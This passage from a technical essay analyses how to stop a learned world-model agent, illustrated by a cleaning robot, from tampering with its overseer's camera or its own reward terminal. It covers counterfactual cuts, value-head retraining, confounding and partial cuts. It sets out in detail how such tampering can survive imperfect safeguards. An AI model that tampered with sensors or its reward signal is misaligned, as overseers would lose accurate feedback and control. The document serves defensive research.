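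The feedback does not always determine the values. Suppose the overseer also cares whether the floor is dry, and in every recorded episode they believed that it was either both clean and dry or neither. Approval of 1 then shows only that $R_{\text{clean}}+R_{\text{dry}}=1$, so the return from a clean, wet floor could be 0.2 or 0.9. Feedback from one episode in which the overseer believes the floor is clean but wet would determine the value. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the human's beliefs about all the observations linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

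To do the calculation, the designer must know the features and the belief function $\epsilon$. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic, since nobody has an explicit list of the features a person uses. They show that a richer set of features can replace the human's own if a linear map translates it into the human's features consistently with the human's beliefs. They suggest adapting large pretrained models to supply such features, but leave experiments to future work.

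The function $\epsilon$ is useful to a planner because it takes the overseer's observations as input. A world model that predicts the picture on the overseer's screen could pass that picture to a separately trained $\epsilon$, so the belief would have a known location outside the latent vector. This would be a deliberately built human simulator. It would work only if $\epsilon$ is right about pictures that the robot's tampering might produce, and if the world model predicts the overseer's screen and not only the robot's own view.

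Micah Carroll and colleagues took a comparable approach to recommender systems in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model on users' past interactions and used it to estimate how preferences would change under an undeployed recommender. The designer can then compare those changes with ones considered safe, such as the drift that would occur without the system's influence, and penalise the recommender for the difference. Farquhar and colleagues' recommender experiment also needed a trajectory of preferences, but its simulation contained them as explicit variables. Carroll and colleagues also tested their method on simulated users, whose preferences they could check. With real users, the designer would have only the estimate, and a recommender optimised against it could benefit from its errors.

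### Searching the world model for the overseer

A 2022 proposal, *Finding Goals in the World Model*, begins a step earlier, by looking for the overseer. It assumes an agent like EfficientZero, a relative of MuZero, with a world model trained only to predict observations. One program searches this model for the operator, a single human who acts as overseer, and works out the operator's policy. Another infers the operator's goals from that policy, and the planner then pursues those goals.

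The inference rests on how much better the operator's policy $\pi$ serves a goal than a random policy $\pi'$ would. Let $V_U(\pi)$ be the expected utility of $\pi$ under a candidate utility function $U$. In a simple version, the probability of $U$ is

$$P(U)\;\propto\;\frac{P_0(U)}{\Pr_{\pi'}\!\big[V_U(\pi')\ge V_U(\pi)\big]},$$

where the prior $P_0$ favours simple goals. Suppose one random policy in 1,000 would keep the room as clean as the operator does, and one in ten would keep it as warm. If the two goals are equally simple, the calculation makes cleanliness 100 times as probable as warmth. The calculation allows for human error because it doesn't require the operator to be the best possible pursuer of the goal.

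The same measure could pick out the wrong agent. The proposal mentions chess programs, evolution and thermometers, which may have simpler goals than a person and do better at them. The search would therefore first need a reliable way to recognise the operator.

It would also have to identify the operator's policy as a computation inside the world model and replace it with other policies. A cut at the overseer's judgement needs much the same ability. According to the proposal itself, nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running in a neural-network world model, and its implementation covers only a very small discrete example. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory from which the proposal borrows, offers a theoretical answer: a computation did not run if the agent's beliefs about the world would allow it to have produced a different output.

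A reader of the post suggested a more direct method, checking which part of the model becomes active when the system talks to the operator or sees them on camera. This is easy to try on a robot that meets its overseer, but it may find only the representation of a person standing in the doorway. It also can't be tried with an overseer who watches from another building. The post itself suggests that the architecture or the training might be changed to make the network represent agents in a specific, identifiable way.

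## Carrying out the cut inside the planner

If the designer has found a part of the latent state that represents the lens, and this part has passed the intervention tests, the planner can apply the path-specific objective with the world model as its simulator. Farquhar and colleagues applied this objective in simulations with named variables. The version described here adapts their formula to a latent vector and is not a published algorithm.

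### Two rollouts for each decision

Let $g$ be an invertible map that splits a latent state into the candidate part $c$ and the rest, $u$. In MuZero, the planner would do the following:

1. Encode the present situation as $s^0$.
2. Apply the dynamics function repeatedly with the default action, and record the candidate part $\bar c^{\,k}$ at each step $k$, as far ahead as the search will look.
3. Run the tree search, but replace the candidate part of every new latent state at depth $k$ with $\bar c^{\,k}$.
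4. Read the rewards and values from the edited states, and continue the search from them.

If $\mathrm{dyn}$ stands for the latent state that the dynamics function returns, the edit at depth $k$ is

$$(c^k,u^k)=g\big(\mathrm{dyn}(\tilde s^{\,k-1},a^k)\big),\qquad \tilde s^{\,k}=g^{-1}(\bar c^{\,k},u^k).$$

Every branch of the tree uses the same default rollout, so the recorded values can't depend on the action the planner is considering. The rollout adds little computation. A ten-step default rollout makes ten extra calls to the dynamics function, and a search for an Atari game already makes about 50.

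In Dreamer, the default rollout starts from the same encoded state as the imagined trajectory and uses the same random draws. The planner has to edit both parts of the latent state, $h_t$ and $z_t$, because Yao and colleagues found that the effect of an edit to $z_t$ persisted through $h_t$. The policy then learns from the rewards and values of the edited trajectories. Dreamer doesn't look ahead when it acts in the real environment, so the cut can affect its behaviour only through this training. The default should come from a fixed policy rather than the one in training because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the usual convergence results for the training algorithm no longer apply if the recorded values depend on the current policy.

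The planner also has to restart the default rollout from the present state at each decision. An earlier method for recommender systems let its comparison worlds drift away from the real one, and Farquhar and colleagues blame this for its poor results over many steps. But restarting also means that if the robot tapes the lens by accident, the next default rollout begins with a covered lens. Peeling the tape off then earns nothing, because the planner overwrites the result with "covered". So the robot leaves the tape on until someone else removes it.

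### Effects that arrive before the edit

MuZero's dynamics function returns the reward for a step together with the new latent state. If the robot tapes the lens and the overseer gives the reward within the same step, the planner receives a predicted reward of 1 before it edits the lens. The designer would need a separate reward head that reads the edited state. This head must not receive the action, or it could learn to predict the reward directly from the act of taping. Any deduction for the action, such as the 0.1 for tape, would therefore have to come from a separate formula. Dreamer's reward head already reads the latent state, so it needs less modification.

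The tape's other effects can also occur before the planner resets the lens. One call to the dynamics function may update the lens, the picture on the overseer's screen and the overseer's belief. If the planner then resets the lens to "open", the screen still shows a clean room and the overseer still believes the room is clean, so a reward head that reads the belief will predict 1.

In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) describe the same limit in a related task. They used simulated interventions to find which object an action affects first, which works only if the effect can't reach another object within one time step. A designer could shorten the time steps, or build a model that computes the lens first, then the picture, then the belief.

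### Values and policies learned without the cut

A planner can't predict rewards indefinitely, so it relies on a value head for everything beyond the last step it simulates. If the value head was trained on ordinary returns, its estimates include the benefit of future tampering.

Suppose taping the lens takes two moves, fetching the tape and applying it, each with a penalty of 0.05. Cleaning also takes two moves, fetching the mop and using it, each with a penalty of 0.15. The robot has time for only two moves, and its search looks one move ahead. The lens is still open after either first move, so overwriting its state with "open" changes nothing.

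| First move | Cost | Original value head | Score | Retrained value head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the tape | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Fetch the mop | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The original value head predicts that a robot holding tape will use it and collect the reward. The search never simulates the taping, so the cut never removes that benefit. After retraining on returns from edited rollouts, the value head predicts that the tape is useless, and the robot fetches the mop. A deeper search would handle this example, but the same problem could occur with any tampering beyond the search's last step.

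The same applies to TD-MPC2. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) defines an action's value in TD-MPC as the expected return from taking the action and then following the policy. It also notes that these values and the policy are learned alongside the world model, so if the policy tampers later, every action that leads towards tampering gets a higher value.

When retraining the value head, the designer has to compute the value targets from edited rollouts. MuZero's value targets include rewards from recorded play, which came through the real channel, so an episode in which the robot happened to tape the lens would restore the benefit of taping to the value estimates. Designers already choose what to leave out of value targets for other reasons. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) presents a robot-learning system whose world model predicts when a human will take over. The designers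 use that prediction to train the policy but keep it out of both the reward and the value target.

The retrained value head may also need a second input. Suppose a dirty floor gradually makes the lens dusty, and the default action is to wait. In the default rollout, the floor stays dirty and the lens keeps getting dustier. In the rollout for cleaning, the floor is clean, but the planner still writes in the lens values from the default rollout. A value head that receives only the edited state can't predict later lens values, because they depend on the dirty floor in the default rollout, so it needs the latent states from both rollouts. With a fixed-state baseline, the lens values never change, so one input is enough.

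MuZero's policy head also needs retraining, because it was trained on earlier searches and directs new ones towards the actions those searches favoured. If they favoured taping, a new search with few simulations may spend most of them on taping.

### Blocking gradients does not change the prediction

Blocking gradients at the lens is simpler than changing the rollouts, but it would not stop MuZero from choosing the tape. Gradients are the derivatives that a training procedure uses to adjust the policy, and blocking them means treating the lens as a constant when computing them. The model would still compute its predictions with the lens covered, so the predicted reward for taping would still be 1. MuZero's search chooses an action by comparing predicted rewards and values, without using gradients.

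Many methods for training a policy on imagined trajectories would also be unaffected. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues point out in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a policy-gradient method needs only action probabilities, values, predicted rewards and the ends of episodes. Such a method makes actions more likely if high predicted returns follow them, regardless of the gradient inside the world model.

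Blocking has some effect if the policy learns by differentiating the predicted reward through the world model. Blocking then holds the lens at the value the agent's own behaviour produced, much as in Taylor's rule, rather than at a default the designer chose. The value head still has to learn from cut returns.

### Latent states outside the training data

After the edit, the model has to continue from a state in which the robot stands beside the camera with an empty roll of tape and the lens is uncovered. It has probably never encountered that combination, so its predictions may be poor even if the designer has located the lens correctly.

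In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether a model can continue correctly from an edited state. They trained a recurrent model with a 192-number hidden state on simulations of two colliding discs, then tried to change one disc's velocity by editing the hidden state. To find the edit, they compared hidden states from pairs of simulations that differed only in that velocity, and kept the main directions in which the states differed. They used a linear formula to calculate how far to move along each direction, given the current positions and velocities and the requested change.

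Four directions were enough for the edit. Liu and Chen edited the model once, ran it for 12 steps without further input, and compared its predictions with the simulator's. They repeated this on three newly trained models, with and without a collision. Two models passed in both cases and the third passed in one. Random edits of the same size failed in all three.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The models had trained on trajectories in which the simulator suddenly changed a velocity, so they had seen the kind of event the edit was meant to produce. They also received numerical measurements of the discs rather than images. Edits to a disc's position failed the specificity controls, which compare an edit with random edits and edits to the wrong disc. Success with one variable therefore doesn't guarantee success with another, even in the same model.

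The effect of the edit also spread quickly from the four directions to the rest of the hidden state. Liu and Chen describe the directions as an entry point for a change, not a self-contained store of the velocity. To make a cut, the planner must remove the effect of the robot's action as well as insert a new value. If taping the lens changes other parts of the latent state, overwriting the entry point leaves those changes in place, and the model may use them to predict that the lens is covered.

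Before testing any small edit, Liu and Chen gave the model an observation with the new velocity and confirmed that it could predict what followed. A designer could give the world model an observation of an open lens in an otherwise identical room, and compare its predictions with those from the edited latent state. If the predictions are wrong even with the real observation, the model can't simulate the situation, but if they are wrong only after the edit, the problem lies in the edit.

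### Default rollouts from a confounded model

The recorded lens values are only as accurate as the default rollout. A model can accurately predict what happens when the robot chooses to wait and still be wrong about what would happen if something forced it to wait, because the robot's choice is evidence about its situation and a forced wait is not.

Rezende and colleagues showed that this distinction affects partial models, such as MuZero, which neither take in nor predict every observation along a rollout. In their illustration, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. In the forest, it can hug the bear, which earns 1 for the teddy and −0.5 for the grizzly, or run away, which earns 0.

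Suppose the agent has learned to hug teddies and run from grizzlies. A model that predicts the reward from the actions alone, without the bear, learns that visiting the forest and hugging earns about 1. The true average for an agent that always hugs is 0.25. The model has learned the left-hand quantity below, while the planner needs the one on the right:

$$\sum_b \frac{p(b)\,\pi(\text{hug}\mid b)}{\sum_{b'}p(b')\,\pi(\text{hug}\mid b')}\,r(b,\text{hug})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_b p(b)\,r(b,\text{hug}).$$

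Here $b$ is the bear and $\pi$ is the policy that gathered the data. The bear is a confounder because it influences both the action and the reward but is missing from the model. Even if the agent makes the right choice only 90 per cent of the time, the model predicts a reward of 0.85 for hugging, so the planner leaves home, although the best it can earn in the forest is 0.5.

The remedy is to have the model predict something that lies between the agent's observations and its actions. One convenient choice is the intended action, before the agent adds any random exploration. The model first predicts that the agent will intend to hug or to run, each with probability 0.5. It then predicts the reward from the intention and the action that follows. Hugging after an intention to hug earns 1, and hugging after an intention to run earns −0.5, so the model correctly estimates that always hugging earns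 0.25 on average, while following the intention earns 0.5. The agent has to act against its intentions occasionally during training so that the model can learn what happens when it does.

Rezende and colleagues trained policies inside both corrected and uncorrected models, using data from an agent that was right 90 per cent of the time in the forest. The policy trained in the uncorrected model had a predicted reward above 0.6 but earned less. The policy trained in the corrected model earned the best possible reward, and its predicted reward was accurate. The uncorrected model also led to visibly lower rewards in a small version of Pac-Man.

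The cleaning robot's default can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a technician tests the camera on half the afternoons by fixing a picture of a clean room over the lens. The robot has learned to wait when it sees the technician, since it gets the reward anyway, and to clean otherwise. One morning it plans for the afternoon, using a model that does not predict whether it will see the technician. In the data, the lens was always covered when the robot waited, so the default rollout, in which the robot waits, predicts a covered lens.

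| Default rollout | Clean | Tape | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded: lens always covered | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correct: lens covered half the time | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The robot waits when it should clean, even though the planner carried out the cut as instructed. If the model predicted the intended action first, the technician would visit in half of its default rollouts, and cleaning would score highest.

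MuZero coped surprisingly well with random environments in Rezende and colleagues' experiments, partly because its value head gives a correct estimate after the first action, which steers the search away from bad branches. A default rollout would not benefit from this, since it takes lens values directly from the latent states. Dreamer is better placed because its policy acts on the same latent state that the model predicts. If that policy gathered all the data, the recorded actions depend only on information available to the model. This may not hold for Dreamer 4, which learns from recorded play by people who may know things that the video doesn't show.

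The remedy covers changes in the agent's policy, but Rezende and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover other interventions in the environment. Overwriting the lens is one, so a corrected model can produce a sound default rollout and still make poor predictions after the edit.

*FIRM-WM* (2026) describes a related gap between training, which checks the model's prediction for the recorded action, and planning, which depends on its predictions for the alternatives. Resani and Shi address this with a simulator that can save and restore its exact state. They run it from the same state under an action and under a reference action, usually doing nothing, and train the model to predict the difference. In a model that learned from images, this reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4 per cent compared with a model trained on the same runs as separate examples. Training from scratch this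 way made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not.

Their method learns the effect of an action and doesn't cut any path, but the paired runs are close to what a default rollout requires. In their tests on a synthetic system, the model with the lowest prediction error did not represent where an action entered the system. Another model, restricted to a single entry point, selected an irrelevant variable every time. Ordinary prediction error therefore can't show whether a model represents the tape as the cause of the covered lens.

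### When part of the effect survives

Suppose the cut is incomplete, so that a share $L$ of the camera's effect on the reward remains. Taping a dirty room then has a predicted reward of $L$ and a cost of 0.1. If the score for cleaning is still 0.6, the robot tapes the lens when

$$L-0.1>0.6,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad L>0.7.$$

That margin depends on the details of the example. If the tape stays up for ten rounds and the floor needs cleaning in every round, taping wins when $L$ exceeds 0.61. If the edit also damages the representation of the floor and removes half the benefit of cleaning, the score for cleaning falls to 0.15 and taping wins when $L$ exceeds 0.25. If tampering can produce a reward of 100 instead of 1, it wins when $L$ exceeds 0.007.

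A real robot could also tamper in many ways. It could tape the lens, turn the camera, dim the lights or stand in front of the dirt. Suppose there are 20 ways, all taking the same effort, and the cut removes the effect of 19 completely but leaves the last untouched. On average, only 5 per cent of the effect survives, but the planner compares all 20 and chooses the one that still scores 0.9.

The risk grows with the number of ways to tamper. If each way independently has a 1 per cent chance of keeping more than 70 per cent of its effect, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent for ten ways and 63 per cent for 100. A probe's average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, because the planner searches for the cases where the probe fails. A more relevant measure is the largest effect that survives in any plan the planner can find.

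### Planning in a model with named parts

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids the search for a variable by having the designer name the relevant parts in advance. The designer draws two diagrams, one of the world in which the agent learns and one of the world in which it plans. The planning world is deliberately inaccurate to remove unwanted incentives. The agent works out the best action in the planning world, then performs it in the real one.

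In the main example, people use an input terminal to send the agent improved versions of its reward function. In the diagram, $I_t$ is the terminal's signal and $X_t$ is everything else, and the agent learns a separate predictor for each. The initial reward function rewards making paperclips. The agent can make ten paperclips, or it can use the terminal to enter a new function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ whatever happens. If the planning world is accurate, the agent enters the new function.

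Holtman removes this incentive by redrawing arrows in the planning world. The arrows that ran from future signals $I_1, I_2,\dots$ to the rewards and the rest of the world now start from the present signal, $I_0$. This amounts to current-reward-function optimisation, so the agent gains nothing by changing the signal. The method combines learned predictors with a graph that the designer drew, and it needs no probe because the signal arrives at a known input to the agent's computer.

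The protection covers the signal but not the physical terminal, which the agent might still take apart for scrap metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the paperclip factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby.

A deliberately wrong planning world can also have odd consequences. In earlier simulations that Holtman describes, the people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal no longer worked, and this affected what the real agent did. An edited latent rollout could cause similar trouble. If the planner treats the lens as uncovered after the robot has taped it, the simulated overseer sees a dirty room and may send someone to clean it, in which case the real robot would prepare for a visitor who isn't coming.

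Holtman also considers planning worlds that are almost black boxes, which are closer to those of MuZero and Dreamer. The designer then has to supply a function that extracts sensor readings from the model's internal state, and the reward function uses those readings. This makes rewards computable, but it also gives the agent a reason to tamper with the sensor that counts paperclips. Redrawing the arrows from the terminal doesn't remove that incentive, because the sensor is part of $X_t$.

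For sensors, Holtman relies on other measures, such as capping the reward at a generous estimate of what the agent could get by doing the task honestly. The cap also makes an incomplete cut less dangerous, because tampering can no longer yield 100 times the reward of doing the task. Another measure is to put burglar alarms around the sensor and the computer. If the penalty for setting off an alarm is 200 times the largest total reward the agent could collect, a plan with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding detection still has an expected penalty of twice that reward. These measures require the world model to predict the alarms well, but nobody has to find the sensor in the model's latent state.

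### How much of the graph the designer must supply

To use the path-specific formula, the designer only has to divide the state into a delicate part and the rest, and choose a default. The world model supplies everything else, including the arrows from the lens to the picture and from the picture to the reward. If the map $g$ separated the lens perfectly at every step, the designer would need to name only one variable.

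If the map is imperfect, the designer needs to know every part of the latent state that holds a copy of the lens's condition, because the planner has to edit them all before the model computes the picture. The designer also needs to know any route by which the action can affect the reward without going through the lens, so that the planner can block it.

A designer could build these requirements into the architecture, following Holtman. Separate learned modules would predict the floor, the lens, the picture and the reward. The floor and lens modules would receive the action. The picture module would receive only their outputs, and the reward module would receive only the picture. Costs would be calculated separately. The planner would make the cut by replacing the lens module's output with its default value. The designer would have to specify the modules' order and connections, but training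 could determine how each one works.

Even this graph would not guarantee a complete cut. The floor module receives the action as input, so it could learn to encode the tape in its output, which the picture module could then use. To prevent this, the designer would need to train the floor module on separate records of the floor, or on episodes in which a technician covered the lens without touching it.
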